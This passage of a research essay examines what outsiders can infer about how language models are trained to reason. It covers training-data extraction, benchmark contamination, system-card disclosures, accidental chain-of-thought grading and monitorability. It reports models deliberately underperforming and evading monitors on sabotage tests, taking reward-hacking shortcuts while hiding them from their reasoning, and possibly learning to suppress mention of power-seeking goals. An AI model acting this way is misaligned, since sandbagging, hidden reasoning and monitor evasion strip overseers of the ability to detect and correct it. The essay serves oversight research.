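Researchers who have a model's weights can leave out the chat format and see what text the model is most likely to produce. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researcher Jack Morris generated 10 million such samples from the smaller version and found that they were mostly mathematics and code.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open models neutral openings such as "Actually," and collected 16,000 samples from each. Programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) together made up 51.7% of the gpt-oss samples, compared with 22.7% for the Qwen models and 19.9% for DeepSeek's. Much of the gpt-oss output also covered difficult material. In one sample, the model invented or recalled a programming contest problem, considered alternative methods and planned a solution.

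This looks like the result of RL on reasoning problems, and gpt-oss did have such training. thezvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* quotes OpenAI's model card, which describes RL techniques similar to those used for o3. But OpenAI also says the pretraining data focused on science, mathematics and coding, which could produce the same topics.

Kwon and Zou's data suggest that topics are a poor guide to reasoning training. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that thinks before answering and one that doesn't, scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics. Topics don't reliably show ability either. Less than 0.2% of the gpt-oss samples were about law, but the models weren't necessarily worse than others on legal tests.

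The text a model produces by default may also mostly reflect its latest training. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* describes how Morris modified the model to remove its reasoning behavior and make it write like a base model again. Pretraining text can therefore still influence a model that seldom produces anything like it by default.

A single striking sample is also hard to interpret. One DeepSeek model produced a math question labeled "human" and a solution labeled "gpt". Kwon and Zou point out that the model could have memorized a training example with those labels or made up the whole exchange.

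### Recovering training examples

The samples are more informative when you give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) did in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Developers usually introduce this marker after pretraining, so the model tends to continue with a question like those it saw in SFT or RL.

Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched its published SFT data for the closest match to each. They compared texts by spelling and also by meaning, which they measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. One sample repeated an arithmetic question from the training data but changed four of the five answer options. It scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning and 0.699 for similarity in spelling. They estimate that matching by spelling would miss at least nine tenths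 of the recoverable data.

High similarity is weaker evidence than an exact copy, since any ordinary school mathematics question will resemble something among 939,000 examples. The results for RL are more convincing. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen2.5 base model trained with RL on published questions, reproduced some of those questions word for word. In some cases, RL had raised the probability of a training question from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This is surprising because the questions are only context in RL, and the reward applies to what the model writes after them. Barbero and colleagues don't know why it happens.

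After each question, the model also wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. The published data contain only questions and answers, so there was nothing to compare the traces with. The method can therefore show which questions a developer used for RL, but not which reasoning the training rewarded.

Given the chat marker that opens a user's message, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote a passage that began "Okay, so I need to figure out" and soon continued "Hmm, let me think". The passage looks like a reasoning trace where a user's message should be, but Alibaba hasn't published the training data that could show where it came from. Closed models are harder to test this way because the company's software inserts the chat markers and users normally can't change them.

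### Completing a test question from its opening words

If a model can write the rest of a test question exactly after seeing only the first part, it has probably seen the question before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used this to test whether contamination explains Qwen's gains from random rewards. The models received the first 60% of each question, without a chat format. The table gives the percentage of questions they completed word for word.

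| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30 questions) | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100 questions) | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Memorization is by far the best explanation, because a model that was just good at guessing how mathematics questions end should also have completed some questions from the two newer sets, and Qwen failed on both.

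Some of its continuations also contained a coherent solution, which suggests that the training data included worked solutions to these questions. This inference is less certain, because after completing a question, the model may be able to solve it without having seen a solution.

The method depends on exact wording. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH question and 16 attempts to answer it. The model reached the right answer for 38.6% of the original questions, but only 19.1% of paraphrased ones. A developer that trained on reworded test questions could therefore largely avoid detection by this method.

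### Searching published training data

Open data allow the most direct check, but a search for exact copies still misses a great deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. They used embeddings to find the closest matches for each test question, then used a language model to judge whether the matches were near-duplicates.

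They found near-duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site Codeforces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the near-duplicates for the contest problems. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, in the RL data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

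These figures need some care because the definition of a near-duplicate includes training problems that are more general than the test problem, and MBPP contains tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that almost any large collection of code will cover. But the judge missed some true matches and the team searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the real numbers are probably higher.

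To see whether near-duplicates matter, the team fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples. In one version, 500 of these were near-duplicates of problems from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. There were four for each problem, a rate based on what the team had found for MBPP in Olmo's data. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this version scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. Olmo 3 didn't improve on a related test of detective stories, but it scored close to chance on that test from the start, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

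A developer could remove every exact copy of a benchmark from its training data, truthfully report having done so, and still have a model whose high score comes partly from near-duplicates. If the model is closed, outsiders couldn't distinguish this from better general reasoning by looking at the score.

### Why different training can look the same from outside

Different kinds of training can produce the same visible behavior. The habit of writing "wait", for example, can come from mid-training or SFT, and RL can make it more frequent.

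A made-up example shows how little such behavior can reveal. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer put reasoning traces into mid-training. They then see the base model correct its own mistakes. If the developer did use traces, the chance of this behavior is 0.9. If it didn't, the chance is still 0.6, because traces also leak onto the web and into ordinary pretraining data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the developer used traces is now

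(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

Self-correction therefore raises the estimate by only ten points, even though it looks like strong evidence. Thousands more examples would hardly help, because they would only confirm that the model corrects itself. If the base model never corrected itself, the estimate would fall to 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, so in this example the absence of self-correction would be more informative than its presence.

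An observation helps most when it would be very unlikely under one of the explanations, so text recovered from a model is better evidence than the model's style. Suppose the model reproduces a long passage from a private collection of traces, and the chance of this is 20% if the developer trained on the collection and 0.1% if it didn't. Starting again from 50%, the estimated probability that the developer trained on the collection rises to 99.5%.

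Lan and colleagues' score also depends on its starting estimate, a 50% chance of contamination before the test. GPT-4o scored 0.855 on GSM8K, which corresponds to a B of about 5.9. Someone who had thought contamination 10% likely should put it at no more than about 40% after the same result.

### The guesses about o1

OpenAI's o1 tested how well outsiders could make this kind of inference. In September 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had used RL to train the model's chain of thought, and that accuracy rose with more RL and more time spent reasoning. It also published a few full traces, in which the model tried an approach, found a problem and changed course. It didn't publish the reward, data or algorithm.

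In a talk that November, the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter discussed four possible ways to produce such a model: training on attempts that pass a check, rewarding individual steps, searching through partial solutions, and training the model to correct itself. In December, Nathan Lambert argued that o1 could be the product of large-scale RL, with no search when it answers.

All of the proposed methods could explain the published traces. Suppose a trace for 37 × 24 contains "37 × 4 is 158. Wait, it is 148." The table shows how three of them might have taught the model to write this, and what DeepSeek reported in January 2025.

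| Method | How it could teach self-correction | DeepSeek's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A program explores many partial solutions, and the model trains on records that include abandoned ones | Tried a form of tree search and had trouble scaling it up |
| Step-level rewards | A grader scores each step, so repairing a wrong one earns reward | Tried it, and found steps hard to define and judge, and the grader open to exploitation |
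| Plain RL | Attempts that catch their own errors reach the right answer more often | Enough for R1-Zero, with an added reward for format |

DeepSeek trained R1 without step-level rewards or elaborate search, and R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as the 79.2% that DeepSeek listed for o1. Neither method was therefore necessary for reasoning at roughly o1's level. Step-level rewards had been a reasonable guess about o1's training, since OpenAI had published a large study of human labels for individual steps in 2023.

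R1 doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1. Suppose that, before reading o1's traces, someone in late 2024 considered search, step-level rewards and plain RL equally likely. They thought that each of the first two would produce traces like o1's with probability 0.8, but plain RL with probability only 0.2. After reading the traces, they should have given plain RL a probability of 0.2 / 1.8, or 11%. R1 showed that the 0.2 was much too low. Raising it to 0.8 brings plain RL up to 33%, level with the others. Rating plain RL above the others would require a further reason, such as the view that a company will usually choose the simplest method that works.

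DeepSeek also had the advantage of a base model that already reconsidered its work before any RL. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often o1's base model did this. If it did so only rarely, plain RL would have had little to reinforce, and OpenAI may first have needed SFT on traces written by people or other models.

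## What do developers disclose about reasoning in training, and how accurate has it been?

Developers of closed models say that they train reasoning with RL, and some say that they use data from other models. They rarely describe the reasoning traces they train on or which text they use to calculate rewards. Anthropic and OpenAI both meant to keep written reasoning out of the reward calculation, but later found that some had been included.

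### What the system cards describe

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests and risks. Someone trying to interpret the model's reasoning would want to learn from it whether the pretraining data contained reasoning traces, whether the SFT data did, whether anything that set the reward in RL could read the reasoning, and whether users see the reasoning itself or a summary.

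Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages, about one of which describes the training data and process. Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", and says the model went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The passage doesn't mention reasoning traces, RL or rewards, and the synthetic data could be worked solutions, rewritten web pages or something else. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeated the passage almost word for word. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the November version either.

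A separate alignment risk update for Mythos Preview gives much more detail. Anthropic discloses there that early training included SFT on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the SFT data using filters that had access to the reasoning. Mythos Preview could therefore have inherited a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if no reward was ever computed from that reasoning.

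Anthropic describes another way that training could indirectly change a model's private reasoning. Mythos Preview occasionally writes text in its answers that resembles its private reasoning. Rewards apply to the answers, so training that makes those passages more user-friendly could also change the reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) each contain the same single paragraph on reasoning. According to this paragraph, OpenAI uses RL to teach its models to think before answering, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. It doesn't mention reasoning traces in pretraining or SFT, or which parts of a model's output are used to compute rewards.

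OpenAI gave a shorter description of its training data in the September card than in the March one. In March, it listed public internet text, data from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. In September, the training section mentioned only "diverse datasets". Elsewhere in that card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to grading during RL. Changes to the data or the grading could affect how the model reasons, but the training section doesn't describe them.

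Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is similarly brief, with about one page on model training out of more than 90. Google DeepMind also did not describe the data mixture in its earlier experiments on Gemini's SFT. However, Google has published the clearest measurement of what happens when the reasoning is part of the input to the reward.

The table compares two closed models with Olmo 3, whose developers released everything.

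| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in pretraining | Synthetic data of an unspecified kind | No mention in the training section | Yes, and anyone can read them |
| Traces in SFT | Yes, from earlier Claude models | No mention in the training section | Yes, and anyone can read them |
| Reasoning visible to the reward | In about 8% of RL episodes, by accident | In 1.5% of attempts, by accident | Anyone can check the code |
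| What users see | Summaries | Summaries | The full reasoning |

The two figures for accidental exposure come from outside the system cards' training sections, which contain almost nothing about either closed model's reasoning.

### Reporting effects without causes

OpenAI has disclosed more about how its models' reasoning has changed than about the training behind the change. It reports in the Astra card that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

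Safety researchers had asked for this kind of disclosure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper calling on developers to report such changes. But we can't tell from a lower score alone what caused it. Astra might write less because it can do more reasoning without writing it out, because training rewarded reasoning that revealed little, or because it learned from the traces of a model that already revealed little.

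Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what changes two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it does write. Pretrained models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture improved this ability too. RL and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The effect of RL evidently varies, since OpenAI had reported in March that an Olmo 3 model's control fell sharply during RL on mathematics.

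OpenAI calls both measures imperfect and expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more capable. The finding about model-generated data makes the lack of detail in system cards a bigger problem. Anthropic mentions such data in six words, and the training section of the Astra card doesn't mention it.

### How open releases compare

Developers who release a model's weights don't necessarily explain how they trained it. Reports on such models usually give the order of the stages and describe the rewards for mathematics and code. They often don't cover the RL on general tasks that tends to come afterwards, where reward models judge qualities such as helpfulness.

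DeepSeek was unusually specific in disclosing that its safety reward model evaluated R1's reasoning and its helpfulness reward model did not. Alibaba's Qwen3 report describes RL on about 20 kinds of general task, but doesn't specify whether the preference rewards covered the reasoning or only the answer. NVIDIA doesn't specify this for its Llama Nemotron models either. For all three developers, the stage that used these rewards was the last before release.

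The Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-4.5 by training three specialist models, for reasoning, conversation and agent tasks, then distilling them into one. The reasoning GLM-4.5 writes for a mathematics problem may therefore have a quite different training history from the reasoning it writes while operating a computer. Zhipu's report doesn't make clear what shaped each specialist's reasoning. A statement such as "we did not grade the chain of thought" would be useful only if it covered all three specialists.

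With Olmo 3, outsiders can search the traces and read the code that calculates the rewards. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copied logic puzzles in the RL data this way, and the Olmo team then fixed the problem. The record is still incomplete because some of Olmo 3's traces came from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose own training is closed.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

Users of the leading closed models generally see summaries of the models' reasoning. An automatic system produces Claude's summaries from its raw reasoning. OpenAI has withheld its hosted models' raw reasoning since o1, and Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries in 2025.

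An accurate summary of a model's reasoning can still leave out details that an outsider would need to see. Suppose a model calculates 37 × 24 by adding 740 and 148 in one attempt, and 730 and 158 in another. Both attempts give 888, and the summary "split 24 into 20 and 4, multiplied each part by 37 and added the results" fits both, although the second attempt contains two errors that cancel out. Summaries also remove most of the evidence about style. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models, but users who read only a cleaned-up version might never notice.

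When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Showing users the raw text would have created pressure to make it presentable, and OpenAI thought those changes would make it unsuitable for monitoring.

Distillation has since become the most prominent reason, because a competitor could use the traces for SFT, much as DeepSeek used traces from its own R1 model to train smaller models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* stressed that protecting exact reasoning traces is important, especially for cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 include classifiers for detecting distillation attempts.

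Hwang and colleagues found that a model learned much less from compressed traces than from full ones, which is independent evidence that the exact wording is valuable. They tried to keep the essential reasoning when compressing, so a model would probably learn even less from a brief summary written for users. Hiding the raw text therefore protects something of commercial value, and may also make it harder for others to copy dangerous skills.

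But this reason applies to the traces themselves, and is a much weaker reason to withhold facts about training. A competitor would learn very little from a statement that no reward model could read the reasoning, or that 8% of episodes were an exception. Some other facts are more sensitive. Anthropic removed passages from its risk update to protect intellectual property, and OpenAI treats the amount of RL it uses as a commercial secret. The review of OpenAI's own incident shows that this amount can determine how reassuring the other evidence is.

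### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic tried to avoid any direct influence on the reasoning during RL, but it reports in the risk update that a technical error let the reward code read Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. The error affected office work, tasks that required operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them.

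The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that a different error of this kind had already affected Opus 4.6. That error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported it in the Opus 4.6 system card, but did not yet know about the much larger one.

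Redwood Research also describes a third case, in which the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, was exposed to the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. The problem was more one of communication than of software, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped clear it up.

How difficult would the 8% error have been to find? Redwood Research estimates that someone checking the exact input to the reward on 100 random episodes would probably have noticed. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is

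1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The chance of finding the earlier error, which affected less than one sample in 10,000, is at most 1%. Checking a few examples by hand is therefore very unlikely to reveal rare errors. It is enough to find common ones, but only if the person checking knows that the reasoning shouldn't be there.

An automatic test could cover far more cases. It would change only the reasoning in a finished attempt, then recalculate the reward. In an attempt at 37 × 24, for instance, it might replace 740 with 750 in the working and leave the answer at 888. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward calculation is using the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that building a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

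The effect of the 8% error is unknown. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a hidden side task while a monitor watches, Mythos Preview succeeded without detection in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also more capable, so the increase can't be attributed to the error.

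The 8% figure also counts cases where the grader received the reasoning, whether or not it affected the reward. A program that only compares the final answer with 888 could receive the whole chain of thought without using it, while a preference model is much more likely to be affected by it. Anthropic hasn't published how often the reasoning changed a reward, which would be more useful.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents are the main influence on Claude's reasoning. He guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of other training. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so rewards for answers may also affect its reasoning. If he is right, even a complete list of the accidents would leave out most of the pressure on the chain of thought.

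### OpenAI's accidental grading

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently managing to keep rewards away from its models' reasoning, citing how frankly OpenAI's o3 described its intention to misbehave. OpenAI then disclosed that language-model graders had been able to read the chain of thought during part of the RL for several recent models, so o3's frankness had been a poor guide to how OpenAI was training other models.

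OpenAI discovered the accidental grading of chains of thought after building a system to detect it automatically and running that system on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that it affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review is based on an early draft of OpenAI's account and discussions with its staff. That model's system card doesn't mention the problem in its training section or in its section on chain-of-thought tests, which OpenAI updated in April 2026.

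OpenAI presented three kinds of evidence that the grading did little harm:

- Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and again found no effect, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on certain properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and these didn't change much. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

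Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion and says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. A large effect on the graders would have shown up in the comparison, and broad damage to the reasoning should have lowered the monitorability score.

Its remaining doubts concern effects too small or rare for these measurements to detect. For example, two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions differ slightly. OpenAI found that letting a grader read the reasoning made no more difference than such a change in instructions, so the reasoning could have changed 1% of the scores without anyone noticing.

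Over a long training run, 1% could be enough to matter. Redwood Research supposes, as a rough guess, that the RL for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of these belonged to affected attempts and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those, the total would be

10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

That may be more training than most published experiments used to study how quickly RL changes a chain of thought. Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining pressure was trivial, because only OpenAI knows the real total.

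Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example of what such pressure could do. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those mentions. They would occur in about 15 of every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same. This would hardly change the monitorability score, which measures other things.

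Redwood Research estimates a chance of around 3% that the grading taught these models to suppress mentions of such goals or something similarly concerning. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage. But researchers might miss an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn not to mention such goals.

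One result in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card is loosely relevant. The model scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on a test of whether monitors can spot scheming. After reading individual cases, OpenAI attributed much of the drop to a mismatch between what the monitor looked for and what the test counted as misconduct. It plans to leave the test out of future cards until it has a better version. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the two models differ in many ways besides the grading. But this was one of the few published tests closely related to the rare admissions that worry Redwood Research.

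How convincing the evidence is also depends on whether readers trust OpenAI. Redwood Research finds OpenAI's case reasonable if readers assume the missing facts are favorable, but unconvincing if they assume OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure them. OpenAI answered the reviewers' most important questions by adding information to its account, which suggests it could have disclosed at least some of the missing facts from the start.

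### Google's measured effect

Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward function had access to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking, or raising the score without properly doing the task, increased by 26%, while words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

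Suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks, and that the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model took a quarter more shortcuts but mentioned about 10% fewer, so counting only the mentioned ones would suggest a decline. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the exposure caused the change, although a single pair of small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a large model.

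Google's and OpenAI's results both fit the view that showing graders the reasoning does harm to the extent that it changes the reward. In Google's run, the reward evidently depended on what the model admitted, whereas OpenAI's graders gave almost the same scores with and without the reasoning. This makes the missing information about Anthropic's 8% more important, because computer use and office work often need graders that exercise judgment, and the reasoning is more likely to affect their scores.

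All three companies disclosed these results voluntarily, and the disclosures are among the most informative evidence available about how closed models learn to reason. They also show that a developer's assurance can be sincere and still wrong, because code written by one of its many teams may grade reasoning even though the company's policy is not to.

### What outside checks would reveal

Public disclosure rules mostly concern data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on how much they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Such an index can show what companies leave out, but it relies on information they provide, so it can miss errors they haven't found. Before Anthropic found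 the 8% error, a statement that it kept reasoning out of the reward would have looked like good disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers data from all stages, including fine-tuning, and has a section where providers list the models that generated their synthetic data. A completed template could therefore reveal that a developer trained on another model's outputs. It wouldn't show what the reasoning traces looked like or how the developer filtered them, and the template doesn't cover which parts of a model's output are used to compute rewards.

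California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a general summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including whether they used synthetic data. A developer would answer yes whether it trained its model on rewritten web pages or on billions of tokens of reasoning traces.

Neither law suits RL well, because the model writes the training text itself. A dataset summary might cover the question 37 × 24 and the answer 888, but the model's working appears only during training. Whether a grader reads that working depends on code that isn't part of any dataset.

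Evaluators working inside the companies could examine training much more closely. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

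With access to the reward code and a random sample of episodes, such evaluators could run the tests that Redwood Research proposes and check whether changing the reasoning changes the reward. METR helped clear up the Opus 4 case, which suggests that outside reviewers can get such answers. The announcements don't guarantee that they will, since evaluators can have access to a company without a mandate to audit its training. Redactions could also remove the scale of the RL, the figure that Redwood Research most needed. But even a heavily redacted report could state whether the reward code took the reasoning as input, and how often that changed the score.

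## Which claims about a model's reasoning depend on undisclosed training?

Claims about how a model came to reason depend most on undisclosed training, and for closed models outsiders usually can't settle them. Anyone with enough access can test what the reasoning text does in the finished model, even without knowing how the model was trained. Supporting a claim that the text would stay candid in other conditions requires either the training history or tests that cover those conditions.

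### Use, origin and candor

Suppose a model writes 740 and 148 on its way to 888. Someone could make three different claims about that text.

| Claim about | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model reads 740 when it produces 888 | Changing 740 in the finished model's working |
| Origin | RL taught the model to split 24 into 20 and 4 | Versions from before and after RL, and the training data |
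| Candor | If the model had copied 888 from an answer key, it would write that down | The training history, or tests in many such conditions |

Testing whether a model uses its reasoning tokens works no matter how the model learned to reason, but it requires access to the raw reasoning, which users of most closed models don't have.

Candor is harder to test because the conditions that matter may be rare. If a model conceals its reasons in 0.3% of cases, 1,000 independent tests still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a way to test widely with little effort. A language model scores each trace for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). But a model that copied 888 and then wrote a complete calculation could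 score well on both.

### "RL taught it to reason"

This claim depends on what the model could do just before RL, and developers of closed models rarely release that version. A large gain during RL isn't enough to support the claim, since even random rewards greatly improved one Qwen model. Without the earlier version, outsiders can still say that the finished model solves more problems with reasoning than without and, if the developer has disclosed it, that the model was trained with RL.

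The claim that RL taught a model a habit can also be ambiguous, because it could refer to the model's own RL or to an earlier model's. The blogger 1a3orn suggests in *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* that developers repeatedly use reasoning traces from one model's RL in the next model's mid-training. If RL taught model A to check its sums, and mid-training on A's traces taught model B to do the same, B would check its sums before its own RL began. The claim would be false of B's own RL, although B might never have learned the habit without A's RL.

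### "It solved this and did not recall it"

This claim depends on whether the training data contained the problem or a close variant, which is undisclosed. Contamination tests can reveal exposure but can't rule it out, so new problems are a safer basis for the claim. 1a3orn used puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate an unlimited number of these, so the model has almost certainly never seen a particular one. However, solving them requires only a narrow range of methods.

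A model can't recall the answer to a new problem, but it may still be repeating a familiar method. Palod and colleagues could attribute some of their maze model's results to approximate recall because they had made all the training data and knew which mazes were unfamiliar. Outsiders wouldn't know which problems were unfamiliar to a closed model. They could still report that the model solved a newly made problem, and how its accuracy changed as the problems became less conventional.

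### "Its reasoning was never shaped to look good"

A developer can believe this and be wrong, as the accidental grading incidents showed. The claim also covers much more than whether a grader read the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, list several indirect influences:

- Training answers to please a reward model can change the reasoning, because the same parameters often produce both.
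- People who see the reasoning while rating answers may pass their preferences on to a reward model that never reads it.
- Developers who use the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in training tasks may, over many runs, favor models whose reasoning doesn't reveal them.

The toy experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* showed that training pressure on the output alone can be enough to obfuscate a model's reasoning. A follow-up, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, suggests using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that training one no longer directly changes the other.

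Without the full training history, a more defensible claim is that the developer looked for rewards computed from the reasoning and found none. Outsiders can add the results of candor tests. Open admissions of cheating show that training hasn't removed all such admissions. Their absence is weaker evidence, since a model that didn't cheat would have nothing to admit.

### "What holds for open models holds for closed ones"

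Whether a finding about one model's reasoning applies to another model depends on how similar their starting models, rewards and amounts of RL are. Redwood Research points out that RL may change different properties of reasoning at different speeds, so a small experiment on one property is a poor guide to how a much larger run changes a different property.

OpenAI's o3 shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Its reasoning sometimes contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A reader familiar with reasoning from many model families says in the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* that o3 is uniquely hard to read, and that R1, Qwen and Kimi are much closer to ordinary English. Someone who had studied only those open models could easily have been wrong about o3, and vice versa.

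Experiments on open models can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is in a closed model. Limits that come from the architecture apply more reliably to closed models, since closed transformers also need written tokens to complete long enough chains of dependent steps. But if the developer hasn't disclosed the number of layers, outsiders don't know how long a chain the model can complete without writing tokens.

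### Korbak and colleagues: informative but fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see reasoning text as an unusual opportunity for safety. When rewards depend only on the answer, the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, much like the network's internal results. The text may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

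"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. On hard tasks, it may have to write its reasoning out because it needs the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may simply tend to write it out. The paper describes this tendency as likely to be less reliable, since a model could lose it and still do the task. Even on hard tasks, a model could write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating part internally.

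The argument from necessity holds up well when the training history is undisclosed, because researchers can measure how well the finished model works without written reasoning, at least if they can switch the reasoning off completely. The argument from tendency and the premise that nothing rewarded the reasoning directly both depend on how the model was trained. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because more RL, direct grading, indirect pressure or new architectures could end it. They recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards.

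Such results can partly substitute for knowing a model's training history, but developers may also train for them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to be monitorable improved its scores in several settings. This is good news if the gains last, but the paper leaves open whether they would survive continued training or deliberate evasion. A high score also doesn't rule out training that shaped the reasoning.

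### METR: informative even when unfaithful

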